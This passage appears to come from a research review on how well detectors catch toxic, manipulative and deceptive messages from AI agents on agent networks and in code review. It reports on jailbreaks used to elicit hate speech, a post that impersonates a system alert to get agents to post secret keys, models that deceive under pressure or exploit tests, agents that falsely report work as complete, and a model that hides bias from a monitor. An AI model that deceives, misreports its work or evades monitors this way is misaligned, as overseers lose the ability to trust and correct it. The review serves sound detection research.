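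The flood also weakens the check on GPT-5.2's labels. Two people labelled 381 randomly chosen posts, and GPT-5.2 matched their labels 91.86% of the time. On average, a sample of that size would contain about 40 toxic posts, about 34 of them from the hour of the flood. The other six or so are too few to show how well GPT-5.2 recognises ordinary insults from agents.

On their first 100 posts, the two people's kappa for the five-level toxicity scale was only 0.44. After they discussed the difficult cases and rewrote the definitions, it rose to 0.75 on the same posts, and it was 0.71 on the rest of the sample. ToxiCR's raters reached 0.92, but they only had to decide whether a comment was toxic.

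The examples that Jiang and colleagues published show how different the classes can look. In the toxic example, an agent mocks another's "braindead takes" and swears at it. The manipulative example invites readers to join a church whose "holders shall be spared" when the machines rise. The malicious example imitates a system alert and tells agents to post their secret keys within ten minutes. The first example contains plenty of cues for a detector trained on insults and profanity, but the other two contain very few.

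Posts about technology were much safer than the rest. GPT-5.2 rated 93% of them safe, compared with 40% of posts about politics. Technical posts are the closest to code review, so Moltbook's overall rate of unsafe posts is probably higher than the rate in pull requests.

### Other ways of measuring

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied far more text, about 394,000 posts and 2.1 million comments, with a method that needs less computation. They used an embedding model to compare each post or comment with typical examples of each class, and gave it the label of the closest example.

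By this method, 3.1% of the items were toxic, 17.3% manipulative and 7.2% malicious, so toxic items made up only 11% of the harmful ones. The researchers do not report how often these labels matched human labels. They say two human experts annotated the 44,376 posts that supplied the examples. Jiang and colleagues' dataset has the same number of posts, but people labelled only 381 of them and GPT-5.2 labelled the rest.

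The method may also respond to a post's subject rather than its intent. It labelled 48% of items about economics malicious, while GPT-5.2 had labelled only 6% of the earlier economics posts that way. Scams may have become more common in the meantime, but honest and fraudulent posts about cryptocurrency also share many words.

Ten accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful items, and one of those accounts posted nearly identical comments. A classifier that mislabeled one of these comments would repeat the error thousands of times, as it would with the templates that reviewer bots use on GitHub.

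*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers a different network, Chirper.ai, where every user is an agent with a memory and usually a written personality. Hashemi and Macy ran Perspective on 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024, and counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5. By that standard, 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once.

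The 31% figure is the share of agents with at least one post labeled toxic, not the share of posts. The agents averaged about 220 posts each, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many of them. If Perspective wrongly flagged one clean post in 1,000, about 20% of agents with 220 clean posts would get at least one toxic label. Hashemi and Macy justify using Perspective by citing earlier comparisons with human annotators, and acknowledge that its errors could affect their results.

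| Study | Material | Instrument | Comparison with human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 Moltbook posts | Language model | About 400 posts, no agreement rate | 3.7% toxic, 12.9% manipulative |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 Moltbook posts | GPT-5.2 | 381 posts, 91.86% accuracy | 10.4% toxic, 6.7% manipulative |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.49 million Moltbook posts and comments | Similarity to labelled examples | No accuracy reported | 3.1% toxic, 17.3% manipulative |
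| Hashemi and Macy | 7 million Chirper.ai posts | Perspective | Earlier studies of Perspective | 31% of agents toxic at least once |

A fifth study, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), measured sentiment and emotion in Moltbook posts and found the tone mostly neutral. Many of these posts could still be manipulative, since an agent can cite a made-up authority or deadline in a neutral tone.

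None of these studies measured how many toxic posts from agents an existing detector misses. The three that report toxicity on Moltbook created their own labels, and Hashemi and Macy treated Perspective's scores as correct.

### Detectors tested on machine-written hate

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *HateBench*, comparing how well hate speech detectors work on human-written and machine-written text. They asked six language models to write about 34 identity groups, such as religions and nationalities. Some requests included a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

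Team members labelled all 11,016 outputs by hand. They discarded the refusals, which left 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. They then ran eight detectors on these texts and on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test with most of the same detectors. The table gives both studies' F1 scores for three of them: Perspective, the open-source Detoxify (in its "Unbiased" version), and TweetHate, which was developed from tweets.

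| Detector | Study | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4 text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Original | 88% | 62% | 68% |
| Perspective | Repeat | 93% | 61% | 48% |
| Detoxify | Original | 70% | 58% | 54% |
| Detoxify | Repeat | 91% | 61% | 59% |
| TweetHate | Original | 84% | 82% | 74% |
| TweetHate | Repeat | 91% | 75% | 66% |

The original study tested eight detectors on text from six language models, and in 46 of the 48 combinations the detector did better on the model's text than on the human comments. Even on GPT-4's text, where the detectors did relatively badly, only Perspective did worse than on the human comments.

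The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the models were answering blunt requests about a named group, whereas the human comments came from ordinary online discussion and probably relied more on context. Becker and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best F1, so the scores in the repeat are somewhat inflated.

Many of the errors on GPT-4's text were false alarms. Perspective wrongly flagged 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 18% of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. If an agent's owner tells it to swear, as the matplotlib agent's owner apparently did, its harmless messages could cause the same kind of false alarm.

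*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports a similar advantage for machine-written text. About 40% of its test data came from GPT-3, and toxicity models were 20% more accurate on that text than on the human-written text.

One likely reason is that language models tend to reuse the same insults. In *Lessons Learned from Generation of Toxic Texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, and the models relied on a small set of insults. A detector that recognizes the common insults should find such text easily.

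The same study suggests caution about training a detector for agents' messages on synthetic insults. Pletenev and colleagues trained models to remove toxicity from text, and the models trained on their machine-written examples performed up to 30% worse than those trained on human examples. A detector is a different kind of model, but the narrow range of insults in synthetic data could also make it less accurate.

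Machine-written toxicity is harder to detect when it is indirect. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) used human annotators because existing classifiers had performed poorly on implicitly toxic responses from a language model.

These tests are also getting harder to run on new commercial models. When Becker and colleagues generated fresh texts with the original prompts, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hate speech, even with the jailbreaks. Mistral-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. The detectors' recall on hate speech from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS is therefore unknown. Different jailbreaks might still work, and an agent's owner can choose a model that refuses less often.

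Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their new texts. When they checked it on the original HateBench texts, it labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. If the models that labelled Moltbook posts also mistook harmless posts for harmful ones more often than the reverse, the published rates of harmful content are too high.

These results make it plausible that a detector trained on human text can recognise open abuse from an agent. They are weaker evidence about ToxiCR and ToxiShield, which were trained on code review and pull request comments and were not among the detectors tested. HateBench covers only attacks on identity groups, which ToxiCR often missed even in human comments.

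Agents' posts differ noticeably from human ones. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), classifiers could tell Moltbook posts from Reddit posts with high accuracy, and Hashemi and Macy found that posts on Chirper.ai became easier to recognise as machine-written over time. But this difference in style does not necessarily make toxicity harder to detect, because an agent can sound artificial and still use the same insults as a person.

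## Tests of toxicity detectors on manipulative language

The Moltbook counts don't show how many manipulative posts a toxicity detector would catch. Two controlled tests from before 2025 come closer to measuring this. In one, researchers wrote harmful sentences and scored them with Perspective. In the other, they trained classifiers on toxic text and ran them on manipulative film dialogue. Neither test included ToxiCR or ToxiShield.

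### SASS

In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote SASS, a set of 250 short examples, to look for weaknesses in Perspective. Eight of the ten categories contain harmful remarks, such as blackmail, sexual harassment and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). The ninth contains harmless sentences that a detector might flag, many with swear words, and the tenth contains neutral sentences.

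The three researchers scored all 250 examples themselves, and 181 were toxic by their scores. Perspective flagged 34 examples, and the published figures imply that only 9 of those were among the 181 toxic examples. Its recall was 0.05, its precision 0.26 and its F1 0.08.

The average scores show how it went wrong:

| Category | Researchers' average | Perspective's average |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 68.2% | 15.7% |
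| Gaslighting | 56.5% | 15.5% |
| Neutral | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Harmless but easy to flag | 5.4% | 80.9% |

In one of the blackmail lines, the speaker offers to keep a secret "as long as you do what I tell you". Perspective gave this line a toxicity score of 11.6%, about the same as a typical neutral sentence. Perspective rated all 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic.

The researchers chose most of the harmful examples because Perspective missed them, so its recall of 0.05 does not show how often it would catch harmful messages in ordinary text. In each harmful category, they tried sentences on Perspective and kept 15 that scored below 50%, then wrote 10 more without checking them. Perspective was therefore certain to miss about 120 of the harmful examples. Its 9 correct flags all came from the roughly 80 unchecked examples, a recall of a little over 10% on those. That figure is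 probably still too low for ordinary text, because by then the researchers knew what Perspective tended to miss. The blackmail line was one of the unchecked examples, so the researchers did not pick it for its low score.

The labels are also debatable. When scoring each sentence, Piedras and colleagues assumed that its writer meant harm and that someone was likely to take offence. One of the gaslighting examples is "You shouldn't think that way", which a reviewer could easily write about a caching strategy. Most of the harmful categories concern prejudice or harassment, so the blackmail and gaslighting rows are a better measure of how well the detectors catch manipulation than the overall recall is.

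GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, did better when its prompt included two labelled examples. Its recall was 0.52, but it also classified 28% of the neutral sentences as toxic.

### MentalManip

For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, so they searched the scripts for phrases such as "you are too sensitive" and trained a classifier to find more candidates. Three students then read each dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation and, if so, which of 11 techniques the speaker used.

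To see whether existing toxicity data would help, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on one dataset at a time. They tested each version on the same 583 dialogues, 399 of them manipulative. The table's last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training data | Contents | Macro F1 | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Other dialogues flagged |
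|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Film dialogue labelled for manipulation | 0.700 | 90% | 53% |
| MDRDC | Malevolent replies on Twitter | 0.595 | 75% | 56% |
| ToxiGen | Hate speech written by GPT-3 | 0.559 | 86% | 74% |
| ToxiChat | Offensive conversations on Reddit | 0.483 | 33% | 19% |

Macro F1 counts the two classes equally, and a program that flagged everything would score 0.41.

Training on toxicity helped the detector recognize manipulation, but only a little. The ToxiGen version flagged 86% of the manipulative dialogues, but also 74% of the rest. The ToxiChat version raised fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the manipulative dialogues. A detector is informative only to the extent that it flags manipulative dialogues more often than others. That difference was between 12 and 19 percentage points for the three versions trained on toxicity, compared with 37 points for the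 version trained on manipulation.

Some of the gap comes from differences between the datasets other than manipulation. The version trained on MentalManip was both trained and tested on film scripts, which gave it an advantage over the others, which were trained on different kinds of text. MentalManip dialogues average 6.5 turns, whereas ToxiGen consists of single statements and ToxiChat's conversations average 2.3 turns. MDRDC, at 4.8 turns, is the closest in length, and the version trained on it did best of the three. Wang and colleagues also toned down profanity in some dialogues to spare the annotators, which removed a cue that toxicity classifiers rely on.

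Even the best version flagged over half of the non-manipulative dialogues. These were in the dataset because a search or a classifier had picked them out as suspicious, so the rate on routine messages would presumably be lower, as ToxiCR's was on GitHub.

### Mistaking rudeness for manipulation

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and treat hostility as a sign of manipulation. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, without giving it examples, on the 899 dialogues that all three annotators had labeled non-manipulative. It classified 312 of them (35%) as manipulative. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, classified 879 as manipulative.

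The researchers noticed that GPT-4 tended to make this mistake when a dialogue contained profanity or other general toxicity but no manipulative intent. They don't report how many of the 312 dialogues fit that description, so this is an informal observation and not a measured cause.

If the same is true of code review, a manipulation detector could flag the insulting but accurate reply about line 40. A project that wants to treat abuse and manipulation differently would need to check that its detector is not mostly detecting abuse.

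### How far people agree

The annotators' agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.596. ToxiCR's two raters reached a much higher kappa, 0.92, for toxicity.

All three annotators agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, so two annotators picked at random would agree about 82% of the time. A detector scored against one person's labels can't be expected to do much better than that. Majority voting removes some of the noise, and on the majority labels the RoBERTa version trained on MentalManip was right 74% of the time. It could therefore still improve before human disagreement became the limit.

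The scores in the table above cover only the 2,915 undisputed dialogues. The best RoBERTa version's macro F1 fell from 0.700 to 0.651 with the disputed dialogues included. A deployed detector would have to handle the disputed cases too.

Fatigue explains some of the disagreement. Annotators said that after long sessions they became oversensitive and saw manipulation everywhere. Definitions of manipulation also vary. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates manipulation from persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates. But one of MentalManip's 11 manipulation techniques, "persuasion or seduction", includes logical reasoning that makes people lower their defences. Under MentalManip's definition, an agent's sound technical argument for merging its code might count as manipulative, and a classifier trained on such labels could flag honest justifications.

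Other datasets show similar or lower agreement. For *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) had five students label 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, and the students' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.429. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but found denial and feigned innocence hard.

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.61 for whether a chatbot was manipulative at all. For particular tactics, it ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure to 0.17 for "negging", or making people feel bad about themselves so that they will comply.

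Raters can agree much more closely when the questions are narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave, and looked for a few specific tactics, such as suggesting that the user is going too soon. The two raters' agreement was between 0.91 and 1.0 on every app. Raters of code review messages might agree more readily on whether an agent gives a deadline as a reason to approve a change than on whether it is being manipulative.

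### Where toxicity and manipulation overlap

Some manipulation is openly hostile, and a toxicity detector should catch part of it. Wang and colleagues count intimidation as toxic speech. The table shows the results of applying ToxiCR's rules by hand to invented messages from a coding agent, each using one MentalManip technique.

| Technique | Invented message | ToxiCR rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
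| Intimidation | "Block this again and I'll make sure everyone knows who broke the release." | 5, threat |
| Shaming or belittlement | "Only an incompetent reviewer would ask for tests on a change this small." | 3, insult |
| Playing the victim | "I've rewritten this four times for you, and it is never enough." | None |
| Playing the servant | "I only want to help your users, who have waited months for this." | None |
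| Evasion | "Tests? What matters is how much cleaner the design is now." | None |

Brandishing anger would usually break the rule against aggression, and seduction could break the rule against flirtation. Denial, feigned innocence and rationalisation break none of the rules.

GPT-4 Turbo's results when naming the techniques partly fit this division. When it labelled a dialogue as intimidation or shaming, it was right nearly half the time, compared with 18% for denial and 6% for playing the victim. It found most examples of all four, so the difference comes from how freely it applied each label, though precision also depends on how common each technique is. Some hostile techniques were also hard to detect, and it found only 26% of the cases of brandished anger.

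A detector can also miss a message that fits a definition of toxicity. Blackmail is a threat, so ToxiCR's raters should have marked it as toxic, but the blackmail line in SASS has no aggressive wording, and Perspective gave it a low score. A toxicity detector is likely to find manipulation only when the wording is openly hostile.

The ToxiChat result gives a rough idea of how much manipulation a toxicity detector might find. The classifier flagged a third of the manipulative film dialogues and a fifth of the others. Film characters often threaten and belittle one another, and the search phrases included "know your place" and "watch your step". Coding agents' messages are nearly all civil, so a toxicity detector would probably find a smaller share of their manipulation.

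### Newer detectors

Most later work has used language models with more elaborate prompts. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise what each speaker in a MentalManip dialogue wanted, then use those summaries to judge whether the dialogue was manipulative. Compared with asking GPT-4 directly, this reduced missed cases from 187 to 130 out of about 605 manipulative dialogues, but raised false alarms from 96 to 110 out of about 270 non-manipulative ones. Macro F1 rose modestly, from 0.649 to 0.685.

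Naming the manipulation technique is harder. Khanna and colleagues had GPT-4o list each speaker's behaviour before inferring attitudes and motives, and its best F1 on the *Survivor* conversations was 0.37.

Detectors score highest on text that language models wrote. Contro and colleagues had three models generate conversations in which a chatbot tries to steer a user, for instance toward a paid upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 0.91 at detecting whether a conversation was manipulative. However, the published counts suggest that about two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative. If so, flagging all of them would score about 0.80. A small BERT-based classifier trained on the same data scored 0.81. Gemini's F1 averaged 0.62 over all the labels, including those for individual tactics. Contro and colleagues do not consider any of the detectors reliable enough for real-world oversight.

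Specific kinds of manipulation may also be easier to detect than manipulation in general. Contro and Brandão (2025) tested several methods of detecting covert sales tactics in 630 generated conversations, and GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt was 86% accurate.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, evaluates a language-model judge that the researchers built to find eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts. It was 57.3% accurate on a harder set of messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and ordinary people had labelled.

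It is unclear whether the judge or the labels were at fault on the hard set. When experts reviewed a small sample of it, their agreement with the judge was weak (an alpha of 0.15), and their agreement with the ordinary people was slightly worse than chance (−0.046). The 57% accuracy may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question as much as the model's ability.

Current models almost certainly detect manipulation better than Perspective did, and a good one can identify clear cases. It is harder to say how much they have improved on the GPT-4 of 2024, because these studies used different texts, labels and base rates. The strongest models of late 2026 may well follow long conversations better, but greater capability will not resolve borderline cases until people agree on what counts as manipulation.

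### Manipulation by language models

Newer benchmarks mostly measure how often models manipulate, and use a detector only as a tool for that measurement. Their results still show what kind of manipulation a detector would have to detect.

Models can produce manipulative language without being told to. Contro and colleagues' annotators found manipulation in 84% of conversations where the model had been told to use a manipulative tactic, and in 75% of those where it had only been told to be persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues recorded conversations about public policy between people and Gemini 3 Pro. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions and was told not to deceive. A coding agent whose task is to get a pull request merged also has to persuade someone, though reviewers usually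 know its goal.

The most common cues in those conversations were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (disparaging a person or group). The last could well trigger a toxicity detector, but appeals to fear and guilt can be polite.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then held a four-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also rated 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10.

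Three strategies had average scores above 3: flattery and excessive empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral. Emotional blackmail, which relies on threats and fear, averaged below 1. Flat denial of facts the user had stated never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises blunt tactics and leaves the subtler ones. If so, the remaining manipulation is the kind that toxicity classifiers are least able to detect.

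The scores are rough. The judge's instructions were to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the model had planned it as a tactic, and not to give zeros lightly, so the totals may be too high. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.459 with those of human annotators after adjustment for individual scoring habits, and the annotators differed widely among themselves.

As the judge, GPT-4o read both each reply and the private reasoning that the model wrote before it, which a reviewer would usually not see. Pretended neutrality is hard to identify without that reasoning, because a message that presents two options evenly looks the same whether its author is neutral or has already decided which one the reader should choose.

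## Detecting deceptive messages from language models

Like pretended neutrality, a false claim about code can be worded exactly like an honest one. Suppose two agents each open a pull request with the description "All tests pass and behaviour is unchanged." The first agent's claim is true, but the second agent knows that its change alters how the program rounds prices. A classifier that reads only the description gives both pull requests the same score, so it flags both or neither.

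*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from 2018 that involved no AI. A malicious commit to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, added a dependency with a backdoor that stole Bitcoin wallet keys. The commit message described a routine update, and the backdoor went unnoticed for several months.

### A limit on accuracy

Let x be the text of a message, and let η(x) be the probability that a message with exactly that text is deceptive. A classifier that sees only x has no basis for treating one copy of x differently from another. Its best choice is whichever label is right more often, so

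accuracy ≤ Σ P(x) × max[η(x), 1 − η(x)]

where P(x) is how often the text occurs and the sum runs over all texts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pull requests and two descriptions:

| Description | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass and behaviour is unchanged" | 80 | 720 |
| "Fully tested and production-ready!" | 120 | 80 |

The best classifier flags every pull request with the second description and none with the first. It gets 840 of the 1,000 right (84%), compared with 80% for flagging nothing. It catches 120 of the 200 deceptive descriptions. To catch the other 80, it would also have to flag 720 honest ones.

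A bigger model or more training data cannot raise this ceiling, because neither adds information about the code. If the classifier also takes the code change, c, as input, the probability in the formula becomes η(x, c), and the ceiling rises or stays the same. For example, someone who reads the code might notice the new rounding rule.

The code alone may not establish deception, because an honest mistake can produce the same faulty change and the same false description. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the agent knew, such as its logs, written reasoning or internal activations.

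### Traces in the wording

Long descriptions rarely repeat word for word, so deceptive messages may differ statistically from honest ones in ways that a classifier could learn.

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports that patterns derived from telltale words help separate deceptive reviews from genuine ones, including new reviews in the same domain. These patterns might not work on messages about code.

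*AgentSWE* (2026) has closer evidence, from the final reports of coding agents that were building other agents. In nine reports, the agents made claims that the record did not support, and in all nine they said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%, but it makes sense that an agent hiding a failure would claim success.

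A classifier could use this by treating admissions of failure as safe, but reviewers need the least help with those. The hard task is to separate true claims of success from false ones, because an agent can word both the same way. In one of the nine reports, Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, a judge had found no matching citations.

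*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how well wording can identify lies and where it fails. It examines a dataset in which the language model Llama-3.3-70B sometimes falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Of the model's 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, as did 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial would therefore catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag 7% of the honest answers.

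This simple rule has an AUROC of 0.916, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counted as half. But 135 of the 260 flagged answers would be honest. 190 of the answers were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest, and any classifier that reads only the answer has an AUROC of 0.5 on them.

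### How often models deceive

How often models deceive depends heavily on circumstances. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral and an "induced" version. The induced version added pressure (such as a deadline with a penalty), an incentive, an opportunity (such as weak checking) or a conflict between goals, but kept the facts and tools the same. The prompts and tools gave the model the relevant facts, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

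| Type of task | Average deception rate, neutral | Average, induced | Range across models, induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27–81% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 11–68% |
| Long projects with many steps | 31.3% | 87.0% | 48–100% |

The coding tasks used functions from 16 real Python repositories, with some tests visible to the agent and others hidden. Exploiting the tests counted as deception, so the 37% figure does not measure how often agents sent deceptive messages. Xu and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate of induced deception because tests can expose a false claim.

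A low rate under neutral conditions did not reliably predict a low rate under inducement. On coding, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 1.6% to 31.7%, while GLM 5.3-Flash, which started slightly higher at 2.2%, rose to only 10.7%.

Adding inducements sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues added them one at a time to tool-use tasks for Claude Opus 5, its deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Blatant pressure may have made the model suspicious. If so, a mild incentive in an ordinary task description could be riskier than blatant pressure, though this result comes from one model and one order of inducements.

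A language model, Claude Fable 5, classified each run as deceptive or not. Its labels matched the combined judgement of human annotators in 97 of 100 cases. Besides the final message, it had the facts of each task and a record of what the agent did, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a reader could detect deception from the message alone.

Researchers also disagree about what deception labels mean. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that a transcript often cannot show that a model is doing this, because the model may be playing a role or responding to a cue by habit.

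One example from Smith and colleagues is a model trained to summarise loan applications under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether the model planned to conceal anything. A reviewer can check whether a description is accurate without answering that question, but anyone testing a deception detector has to answer it for every example.

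### Finding the liars in Mafia

In the party game Mafia, a few secret "mafia" players try to avoid exposure while the group votes on whom to remove. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games, each with two mafia among ten players, and compared them with 28 games between people. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts without the players' roles and named two suspects in each.

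| | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that the models deceived better than people did. They report no significance test, and their averages count each game once for every day of play. On the first day, the detector named at least one mafia player in 11 of 35 model games and 13 of 28 human games, a gap that chance could easily produce. By the fourth day, few games were left and the gap had reversed, to 7 of 9 model games and 5 of 8 human games.

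The transcripts also differed greatly in length. The published averages are 269 messages of 110 words each for a game between models and 73 messages of 6 words each for a game between people. One kind of transcript may simply have been harder for the detector to analyze.

The study's detector beat random guessing on average, which suggests that conversations contain some clues to deception. But some of those clues came from how players voted, and a single pull request description has no voting history.

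### Comparing the message with the code

The easiest extra input to obtain is the code change. Zhang and colleagues tested how well six open language models could judge whether a commit message matched its code. They took accurate messages and had a language model corrupt some of them according to seven rules, such as replacing a file name or changing the stated purpose.

On average, the models detected 86% of the corrupted messages but also flagged 36% of the accurate ones. If 2% of real messages were wrong, roughly the rate of severe mismatch that Gong and colleagues found in agents' pull requests, fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct. Stronger models would probably do better, but the test's artificial errors may have been easier to detect than real ones.

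The models detected incorrect file paths and components more easily than incorrect purposes. This limits their use for detecting deception, because a deceptive author can list every changed file correctly and lie only about the reason for the change.

The framing of a pull request can also sway automated reviewers, because language models that judge code respond to superficial cues. Moon, Hwang and colleagues found this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also reports it.

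### Comparing the message with the agent's record

Reviewers cannot confirm every claim an agent makes by reading the code. If an agent says it ran a test or deployed a fix, the evidence is in the record of its commands and their output.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents. It found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 of them (37%). A claim counts as unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the record supports, so the term includes honest mistakes.

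Many of the unfaithful claims they studied appeared alongside real work. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

Their detector, FaithDetector, splits a report into separate claims and checks each one against the agent's earlier actions. It looks for common problems, such as overstated success or a test result from an older version of the code. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

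| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple question | 78.8% | 59.7% | 67.9% |

These scores are for the unfaithful claims among the 2,356 that the researchers could classify as faithful or unfaithful from the records. The published rates imply that about 480 claims were unfaithful, of which FaithDetector missed about 60 and the simpler method missed about 195. Both methods had the same evidence, so the difference came from how they used it.

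FaithDetector sometimes applied too strict a standard of proof. In one report, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The command had succeeded and normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file was there. The results also leave out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records, which a deployed detector would still have to handle. The same team designed the detector and labelled the test data, so an independent test would be valuable.

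### DECOR

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method. It needs a message and a written context that contains the relevant facts. One language-model agent breaks the context into single facts and gives each a weight, from 1 for background to 3 for decisive. Another agent gives the message scores from 0 to 1 for leaving out, misstating, avoiding or obscuring each fact.

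If mᵢ is the average of the four scores for fact i and wᵢ is its weight, then

deception index = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the context for the invented reply, in which an agent falsely claims to have run the full test suite, contains two facts. "The agent ran no tests" has a weight of 3 and scores 1 for omission, 1 for misstatement and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.5. "The maintainer asked about time zones" has a weight of 1 and scores 0. The index is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4, or about 0.38. Without the first fact in the context, the index would be 0.

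Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses from the model DeepSeek-R1, 47% of which human experts had labelled deceptive. With GPT-4o doing the analysis, DECOR reached an AUROC of 0.935, barely above the 0.931 of the best competing prompt. Asking GPT-4o directly whether each response was deceptive gave 0.899. Using Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4o raised DECOR's AUROC to 0.974.

DECOR did much worse on 47 longer conversations, with an AUROC of 0.654. Asking a model the simple question gave an AUROC of 0.399, which is worse than guessing.

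Many of the test contexts made detection easier by stating the deceptive plan. In one, a speaker has won no national academic award but wants to claim one to impress an audience, and DECOR gave both facts the highest weight. A pull request reviewer would rarely have such an explicit statement of the author's aims.

DECOR's published failures include a reply in which a salesperson admitted that a product was not made for sensitive skin but still steered the customer toward it. DECOR scored this reply 0 on every fact, which fits the earlier evidence that manipulation does not require a false statement. It also flagged an honest response because it treated the phrase "focus on personal well-being" as a false hint of illness. None of the tests involved code.

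### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can read that too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested such a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, alongside three detectors that use a model's internal activations or the probabilities it gives to possible answers.

The researchers used two kinds of lie. In one test, they used prompts that led models to lie about trivia the models knew. In the other, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberate poor performance at maths. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest messages correctly labelled honest. Guessing scores 0.50.

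| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the message | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations while answering "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

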